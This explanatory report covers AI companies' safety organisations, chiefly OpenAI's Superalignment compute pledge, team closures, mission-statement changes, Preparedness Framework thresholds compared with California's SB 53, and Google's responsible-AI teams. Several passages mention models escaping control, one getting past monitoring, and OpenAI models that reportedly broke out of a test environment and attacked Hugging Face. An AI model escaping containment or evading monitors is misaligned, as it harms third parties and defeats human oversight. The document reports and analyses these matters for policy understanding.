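The schedule was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the final year. If most of it was due in the final year, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

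Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but leadership routinely denied the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

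Farrow and Marantz later reported that the team had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, citing four people who had worked on or closely with it. A researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the two journalists that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

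The two reports broadly agree, though both rely on unnamed people and may share some sources. The figure of 1 to 2 percent is below even the reading of 5 percent a year, unless OpenAI's total compute had grown substantially since July 2023. If it had grown to two and a half times its July 2023 level, 2 percent of the new total would equal 5 percent of the old one. The reported numbers therefore don't prove a breach under every reading of the pledge. But when the recipients of a promise can't turn it into a budget, they have little to appeal to if a manager refuses a request.

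In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to set aside compute for safety. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts throughout the company, not for one team. Altman likewise promised the compute to safety "across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

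OpenAI was right that it hadn't reserved all the compute for the 25 people on the Superalignment team. In its 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it had reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, and a year later it described the purpose as safety in general, which the announcement had treated as separate work. Under the later wording, compute spent on keeping ChatGPT from spreading disinformation could count toward a pledge about controlling superintelligence.

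The pledge's stated purpose thus widened while a large resource was at stake, which makes this a fairly clear case of boundary-work. The change doesn't show anyone's motive, since Kwon and Altman may have believed the company had meant the wider purpose all along.

### Why Leike left, and what happened to the research

In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win its arguments over compute. Five of them said the team's access to compute worsened after the failed firing. Another said the problems had existed from the start.

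OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time and had reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

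Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theorizing about future ones. If that is the better way to learn about superintelligence, there is less need for a separate superintelligence team. The argument doesn't explain why the company turned down the team's requests while the team still existed.

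An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave another explanation in 2026, which thezvi quotes. He wrote that the alignment team still existed, that it was among the company's largest and most compute-rich research programs, and that closing a team "usually has more to do with people than functions". When asked whether anyone on the team worked on existential safety under another name, he answered "no more or less than the original superalignment team". His examples were looking for deceptive behavior, getting models to confess, and supervising their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

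Roon is on the team, so he knows its work and has a reason to defend it. thezvi accepts that the work is real and worth doing, but considers most of it "mundane alignment", meaning work that improves current and near-future systems in the hope that the methods will still help later. He thinks this was also true of Superalignment. The two more or less agree that the research continued, but they disagree about whether it was ever a plausible way to control a superintelligence, which can't be determined from how OpenAI organizes its teams.

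OpenAI's job advertisements support the claim of continuity, at least for research on supervision. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that studies how increasingly intelligent systems "can be supervised, constrained, and corrected". The same team builds oversight tools that OpenAI already uses, including code review and monitoring for its coding agent, Codex. Another advertisement, on a job board run by The Rundown AI, refers to AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its own successors. The aims listed in *Research Program Manager, Alignment* include avoiding "catastrophic behavior" and keeping systems controllable. None of these advertisements mentions extinction, but the extreme case is recognizable in all of them.

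OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent alignment researchers. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that it wanted to support independent and conceptual approaches outside those companies. This division fits Altman and Brockman's preference for experiments, but it leaves the more theoretical work to people who have no say over OpenAI's models.

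### AGI Readiness and Miles Brundage

The AGI Readiness team worked on a different part of the problem. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was responsible for thinking about policies that would help both OpenAI and society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), Fortune (2024) reported. He worked on the social effects of language models and AI agents, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which uses control over computing power to govern AI. This work would have been needed even with a technical solution to alignment, because people would still have had to decide who could use an aligned system and under what rules.

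Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and his account was much less accusatory than Leike's. He wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints and to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside", as Futurism quotes him. He also said that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. Many headlines featured that warning, but Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it. He added that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

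The team closed when Brundage left. Its sub-team for economic research moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other staff went to various teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. The explanation roon gave fits the economists well, since their work continued with a new manager. It fits some of the others less well, because reassigning people can end a line of research even if everyone is offered another job. One researcher who had worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, digital sentience and the governance of AI agents left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that there seemed to be no place to continue that kind of work.

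### Was Mission Alignment a safety research team?

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, about a month before Brundage left. Its leader was Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as a safety researcher. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team "Superalignment's successor", which would make this the second time OpenAI closed its main group for superintelligence research.

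The Mission Alignment team's stated purpose doesn't support that description. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the team to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In a speaker biography, OpenAI (2026) says Achiam supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". In explaining the team's closure, OpenAI similarly described it as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI, Data Phoenix reported.

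The best evidence for the other view seems to be an OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*. Some press accounts connected Mission Alignment with an OpenAI team that works to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That phrase comes from the advertisement, which lists the job under "Alignment", not "Mission Alignment". The duties are technical: designing experiments, measuring risks, and studying how alignment changes as models get more compute and data.

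On this evidence, Mission Alignment was not a safety research team, and Superalignment's research had passed to other groups before Mission Alignment existed. It is understandable that people mistook it for one, because the Alignment team used "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intent, while Achiam's Mission Alignment team meant keeping a company and its staff committed to a purpose.

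Closing the team could still have mattered for safety. According to Data Phoenix, its tasks included keeping OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the company's mission. If Achiam's staff really did this, they provided a kind of internal accountability, and the closure removed people whose job was to question the company's conduct. If they mostly explained the mission to new employees, the loss was smaller. The effect on safety depends on what the seven people did each week, which can't be determined from the team's name.

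Achiam's next job was closer to research. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said that he and Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, would study how the world will change in response to AI. They planned to publish on large structural changes, and an early paper dealt with AI and international security. This research resembles Brundage's work on preparing society more than Leike's on controlling models. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

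That same month OpenAI acquired a Strategic Futures team. Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the team's main question was how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. OpenAI's work on society's readiness for AI had thus had three names in two years. The company made larger changes to its technical safety organization in 2026. It merged its safety and research teams under one leader and dissolved its Preparedness team, which the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes as responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks.

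### "Safely" in the mission statement

OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission that Achiam's team promoted. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change in OpenAI's filing for 2024, the yearly form in which tax-exempt organizations in the United States describe their mission. The filing became public in November 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares all the versions.

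| Years covered | Wording about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity", as well as the 2021 wording | Yes |
| 2024 | None | No |

OpenAI's full mission statement for 2024 is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It drops all reference to safety, which is a bigger change than the loss of the word "safely". Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained that word, but the versions she prints have it only in 2022 and 2023, and the others use "safe".

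OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits, so the new wording served "the same goal". On this account, safety became a means to the mission. Kwon had given the senators almost the same shorter wording in the summer of 2024, well before the filing appeared and more than a year before OpenAI completed its restructuring as a more conventional for-profit company. The restructuring therefore can't fully explain the missing word.

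Ebrahim sees the new wording as a sign that OpenAI puts profits ahead of product safety. He also cites the end of Mission Alignment, which is weak evidence if the team didn't do safety research. The deletion of the phrase about financial return is stronger evidence, since it matches a change in who owns the company and what they can earn from it.

The wording of OpenAI's mission may have legal consequences. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the board of the for-profit company must consider only the mission when it deals with safety and security. Ebrahim argues that a mission that doesn't mention safety gives outsiders less to hold the board to. He also notes that a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation may be able to halt a product release, and that OpenAI's website still names safety as part of what the mission requires.

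The filings are weak evidence of how much safety research OpenAI does, because they don't include how many researchers it employs or how much compute they get. In 2023, when the mission statement still contained "safely", OpenAI was already refusing the Superalignment team the compute it asked for.

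## Catastrophic risk: thresholds, categories and OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's mission statement is too general to test a model against. Its safety framework makes more exact commitments and deals mainly with catastrophic risk. Companies set their own thresholds for how much harm counts as catastrophic, as lawmakers have since 2025, and the numbers differ widely.

### From a category to a rule

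"Catastrophic risk" is too vague to test for, so a company first lists the kinds of harm it will watch for. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the harm became realistic. It then commits to a response for any model that reaches the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists the usual responses, including tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), limits on what users can get out of the model, and a halt to deployment.

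The test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen shows how this works. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, biological and chemical capability is one of three "Tracked Categories". It has two thresholds:

- **High:** the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.
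- **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without a person when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The date is fixed at 2021 because, if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every model could look like a small step beyond the last, and none would ever cross the threshold.

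Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests that cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the biological agent. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process.

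The rule depends heavily on judgment because the thresholds are described in words and the group weighs all the evidence instead of reading off a score. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, find that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

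### How many deaths make a catastrophe

OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines numerically. It says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

California has a much lower bar. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers only harm that results from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

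In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework and acknowledged that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | Four further criteria for tracking a capability |
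| California's SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss | A single incident, caused in one of the three ways |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | A single incident, given as an example within a broader definition |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's threshold for the number of people harmed is about 40 times as high as California's, and its threshold for financial damage is at least 200 times as high.

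Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find security holes in a hospital network's software. The gang members plan and direct the attack themselves. The hospitals lose their computer systems for several days, 70 patients die, and the damage comes to $300 million.

This cyberattack is not severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, because 70 deaths are far short of thousands. The deaths exceed SB 53's figure of 50, but the attack falls outside the law's definition because people supervised it throughout, it involved no CBRN weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control. It does count under the Frontier Governance Framework, since more than 50 people died and OpenAI's description of cyber risk includes helping malicious people carry out large attacks.

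If the gang had instead given the model a goal and left it to run the attack alone, with the same number of victims, the incident would also be catastrophic under SB 53 because the model would have acted independently.

An incident below OpenAI's bar for severe harm can still involve a capability that OpenAI restricts. OpenAI uses the bar to help decide which capabilities go on its list, then uses each capability's threshold to decide what happens to a model. A model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would reach the High threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI would have to apply safeguards whether the likely victim was one hospital network or a national power grid.

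SB 53's single-incident requirement excludes harms that add up across separate incidents. If a chatbot gave bad answers to people in a mental health crisis and 60 of them died over a year, the total would pass 50, but these would normally be 60 separate incidents. None of them would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control either, so SB 53 would not cover the deaths, however many there were.

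### Where the figure of 50 came from

Lawmakers in California and New York both lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act originally applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and now applies to more than 50. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

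In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on events with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) included California's definition as part of its scope.

The legislative findings at the start of SB 53 don't explain why the threshold should be 50. The definition of catastrophe was one of several terms that legislators negotiated. Lowering the threshold to 50 widened the definition, but they narrowed the bill elsewhere to meet opponents' concerns. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

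California's law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but lets each large developer decide how capable a model must be before the developer has to act. The developer must publish a framework and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What left OpenAI's list in 2025, and what joined it

OpenAI revised its list in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and explained each change. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

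1. Plausible: someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that follow the danger closely.
3. Severe: the possible harm reaches the scale of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a workable way to undo it.

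The revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It would also continue to study how persuasive its models are.

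OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, but severity is the most likely one. A campaign that swings an election may kill nobody and destroy no property, so it would score zero on a scale that measures harm in deaths and dollars. Someone who considers the loss of a fair election catastrophic will think the scale is wrong. Defenders of the change can answer that a framework needs testable thresholds, and that it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be before a company should withhold it.

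OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to a new group of "Research Categories", which it investigates without applying the full system of thresholds. It thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it moved them because it can't fully study them. The knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified.

The new tracked category was AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. It had been part of a broader category, model autonomy. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an advance like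 the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

OpenAI worries that faster research could produce new abilities before people can find and control their dangers, possibly including the danger of losing control of the system itself. This path to harm is at least as indirect as the one from persuasion to a damaged democracy. OpenAI's case for treating the two risks differently must be that losing control of AI might be irreversible and could harm people on an enormous scale. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that the numerical definition of severe harm can't confirm or refute.

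The required responses also vary by category. A model that reaches High for biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before release, whereas one that reaches High for self-improvement needs only strong security controls. OpenAI treats the High threshold for self-improvement mainly as a warning that it must make large investments in safety research and security before a model reaches Critical.

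### Manipulation at Google, and back at OpenAI

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. In a report to the OECD in April 2025, Google (2025) described two sets of these levels, one for misuse and one for deceptive alignment, which is roughly the danger that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Harmful manipulation was added in version 3.0, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to September 22, 2025.

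Google justifies its list as a whole by saying that "early research" found these areas the most likely to lead to severe harm from future models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports this and notes that the framework contains no formal method for choosing the risks. Google and OpenAI both appealed to severe harm but made opposite decisions about closely related risks. They may have counted harm differently, or disagreed about how manipulative future models will be.

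The companies' research probably differed less than their lists did. Google already tested its frontier models for persuasion in April 2025, before it added manipulation to its framework, and OpenAI kept studying persuasion after removing it. The changes to the lists affected whether a finding could trigger a required response. A researcher at OpenAI could still show that a model was unusually persuasive, but the Preparedness Framework no longer contained a persuasion threshold that could delay the model's release.

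European law then brought the subject back. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers four main risks, which METR (2025) listed in a template for companies: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU published the code two months before Google's revision, so it may also have influenced Google. In June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) included the misuse of highly manipulative models among its risks.

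OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, with election interference as one example. It set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for this one, and called its approach "exploratory". It still argued that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand, so listing the risk had not changed its view of how to handle it. This resembles the gap between formal structure and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described, except that OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document.

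OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore includes manipulation in the list it has for regulators but not in the one it describes as its own.

### Three shared risks and two exceptions

The companies' lists are very similar, except on manipulation. *Whose Safety?* finds that frameworks with different names and structures converge on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so they would not oblige a company to act if its model performed worse for one racial group, or systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for jobs or housing.

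The list of dangers may be right, but the companies' agreement on it is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read one another's work. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. California's legislators described the companies' voluntary frameworks as industry best practice and wrote the same three risks into SB 53, which companies now cite in their frameworks.

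Two companies have broader lists. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

These exceptions matter for the study of bias in a hiring model. NVIDIA's framework covers a finding of large-scale unlawful discrimination, while at OpenAI the same finding would have to go through some other policy. A safety framework can therefore include discrimination. But a committee review is a milder response than a halt to development, so NVIDIA's example doesn't show that a company would stop work on a model because it discriminates. Both companies also sell mainly to other businesses, which may worry more about breaking discrimination law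 than about a model escaping control.

### The Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, three months after announcing Superalignment, OpenAI created the Preparedness team to do this kind of assessment. Superalignment focused on future superintelligence, while the Preparedness team worked on the harm that existing and upcoming models could cause, either through misuse or by acting on their own.

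The announcement came during preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) summarizes a statement dated October 26 in which the company described the Preparedness Framework it was developing. OpenAI (2025) dates the first published version to December 2023.

The team's subjects included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, the manipulation of people, and systems that escape control or improve themselves, according to *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. The team also designed ways to contain these risks. Under the April 2025 framework, though, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend or oppose a release, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. The team influenced these decisions by producing the evidence for them.

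In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still included the "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who could propose changes to it. Within three months, the company and the Financial Times gave contradictory accounts of whether the Preparedness team existed.

### "Disbanded" and "not disbanded"

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarized for The Next Web in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff on existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change streamlining. It came ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public and weeks after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

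OpenAI disputed the account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

Constantin added the denial to the article on August 18 and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Other outlets had meanwhile repeated the story. Dent (2026) attributed the change to a restructuring in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. These articles relied on the Financial Times, so they add little to the evidence.

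Both sides agree that the work continues and that senior specialists lead it, each responsible for a particular subject. Constantin writes that the assignment of these subjects to senior staff in existing teams "is not in dispute". OpenAI hadn't previously named Jain as the executive above them.

They disagree about whether this arrangement is a team. If a hospital closed its infection-control department and placed one specialist on each ward, all reporting to the medical director, a reporter could accurately write that the hospital had disbanded the department. The hospital could reply that its infection-control team was still there, meaning the specialists and their work. Likewise, OpenAI disbanded its team if a team needs its own manager and a shared plan, but not if a team is simply the people who do a certain job.

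In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether anyone still held the post of Head of Preparedness, whether the specialists shared a budget and staff, or who put their findings together, so it is unclear how much had changed. The subjects it named are the three tracked categories in the April 2025 framework, so each category appears to have a leader. But OpenAI named no one below Jain who is responsible for all three, and a head of safety has many other duties.

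Someone needs to look across the categories because some dangers combine them. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for a long time might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might notice the hacking ability, while a specialist in AI research might notice the ability to work alone. Under the new structure, the Safety Advisory Group or Jain could still connect the findings, but this depends more on people outside the specialist groups. This one reorganization can't show whether companies do better with a separate safety team.

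### A framework under revision

On August 18, the day of its denial, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its unreleased Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards.

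Two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said that with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security holes and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical.

This was a serious test of the April 2025 rules. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The August pause shows that the company was willing to stop some training at considerable cost. But it was still preparing the update in mid-August, so the most demanding part of the framework was unfinished shortly before OpenAI needed it.

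On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal to work towards and said it was still developing a framework for these practices.

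OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is organized by the stages of a model's life rather than by types of harm. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, the company shifts its focus to large-scale misuse and misalignment.

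This order suits what went wrong that summer. Much of the April 2025 framework concerned what OpenAI must do before releasing a model, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Containment during research applies whatever kind of harm a model might cause, including kinds no one has listed. But sandboxing a model doesn't show whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. OpenAI still needs specialists to test for that, and a threshold at which the result changes what the company does.

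## Responsible AI and AI ethics: teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Google, like OpenAI, tests whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Until September 2026, the people who ran those tests worked in a Google DeepMind team called "AI responsibility". The name is a variant of "responsible AI", a label that companies first used for work on biased software and careless handling of personal data.

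### A corporate label and an academic field

The term "responsible AI", a corporate label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, spread around 2018, when large technology companies published AI principles. Microsoft's six principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google published its principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google's principles included avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and the company also listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons. Both companies treated safety as one part of responsibility. They then needed staff to apply the principles, and many of the new teams had "responsible" in their names.

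AI ethics is research on the harms AI does to people and groups. It is an academic field with its own conferences and journals, and its researchers can conclude that nobody should build a certain product. A responsible AI team usually has to assume that its company will build the product, and asks how to do it well. The company also sets the standard the team applies. In 2025, for example, Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of applications it had ruled out.

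Google now uses the label "responsible AI" very broadly. In the foreword to the *Progress Report* (2026), its yearly account of responsible AI, Google writes that "Responsibility is not only about stopping bad outcomes" and that it also means giving people broad access to AI's benefits, such as flood forecasts. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety leaves out work that only aims to improve life, so in this respect Google's label covers more than the broadest common meaning of "safety". The report's chapter on researching risks includes a partnership to study how AI could help treat anxiety, depression and psychosis, which may be valuable medical research but doesn't reduce a risk from AI.

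### Hiring bias in a university and in a company

Suppose researchers find that a model for ranking job applicants gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. Academics in AI ethics could publish the result and argue that employers should stop using such models. A responsible AI team would more likely measure the gap, try to reduce it by retraining the model, and record any remaining gap in a model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works.

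Even if the experiment is identical in both places, the company's researchers need more people to agree before the results can be published or used. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, who left Google's Ethical AI team in February 2022, described an arduous process for getting papers approved. She called it arbitrary because a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it.

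Ethics teams also have difficulty getting products changed. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer in Google's Responsible AI division, told Tech Brew that teams outside research did not have to get ethics reviews from his division. His colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would make the product better. If that failed, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". He said the YouTube and Safe Search teams were exceptions, which sought out reviews because their customers complained when things went wrong. Lemoine still thought Google was heading in the right direction.

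Responsible AI is also less clearly about fairness than it once was. Most of the groups that Google put under the label in 2021 worked on fairness. In its 2026 report, Google gives cybersecurity, the accuracy of answers, mental health, and children and families as examples of its research priorities. Google may well still study discrimination, but readers can no longer tell from the label who would handle the hiring study.

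### The Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy they consume and the biased text they learn from. Google executives demanded that she retract it or remove the names of the Google authors, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). Gebru, who had set conditions for staying at the company, said in early December that Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

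Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" fell short of Google's bar for publication because it ignored too much relevant research. A peer-reviewed conference on fairness and accountability published the paper in March 2021, so academic researchers in the field had accepted work that Google had refused to put its name to. Their acceptance doesn't prove that Dean was wrong about the gaps, and an employer may set a higher bar than a conference does.

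About two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a long list of demands for new policies and leaders. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its network. It dismissed her on February 19, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. Tech Brew connected both departures to the disagreement over the paper, but Google disputes that account.

The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google announced a reorganization that put the Ethical AI team and several fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who reported to Dean. A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that the executive who had dismissed Gebru would no longer oversee these researchers. Croak said that people in the field disagreed about principles, and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Her new role in effect gave her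 a say in the answer at Google. She wanted people in the field to discuss their disagreements more diplomatically.

The new organization, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, combined five or six teams. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product, said the merger made it easier to set shared goals and get attention from Google's leaders. For example, staff could start building tools that produced model cards automatically. Google also moved its accessibility team to another part of the company. In Hanna's view, the remit of responsible AI did not grow.

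In May 2021, Croak promised to double the AI ethics staff to 200 people. A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew a timeline or any figures. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said the teams were still growing. Dylan Baker, an engineer who had left with Hanna, thought money and staff were irrelevant because Google could still fire everyone on the team whenever it wanted, and the team had little power to make the company change a product.

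### Splitting the label in 2024

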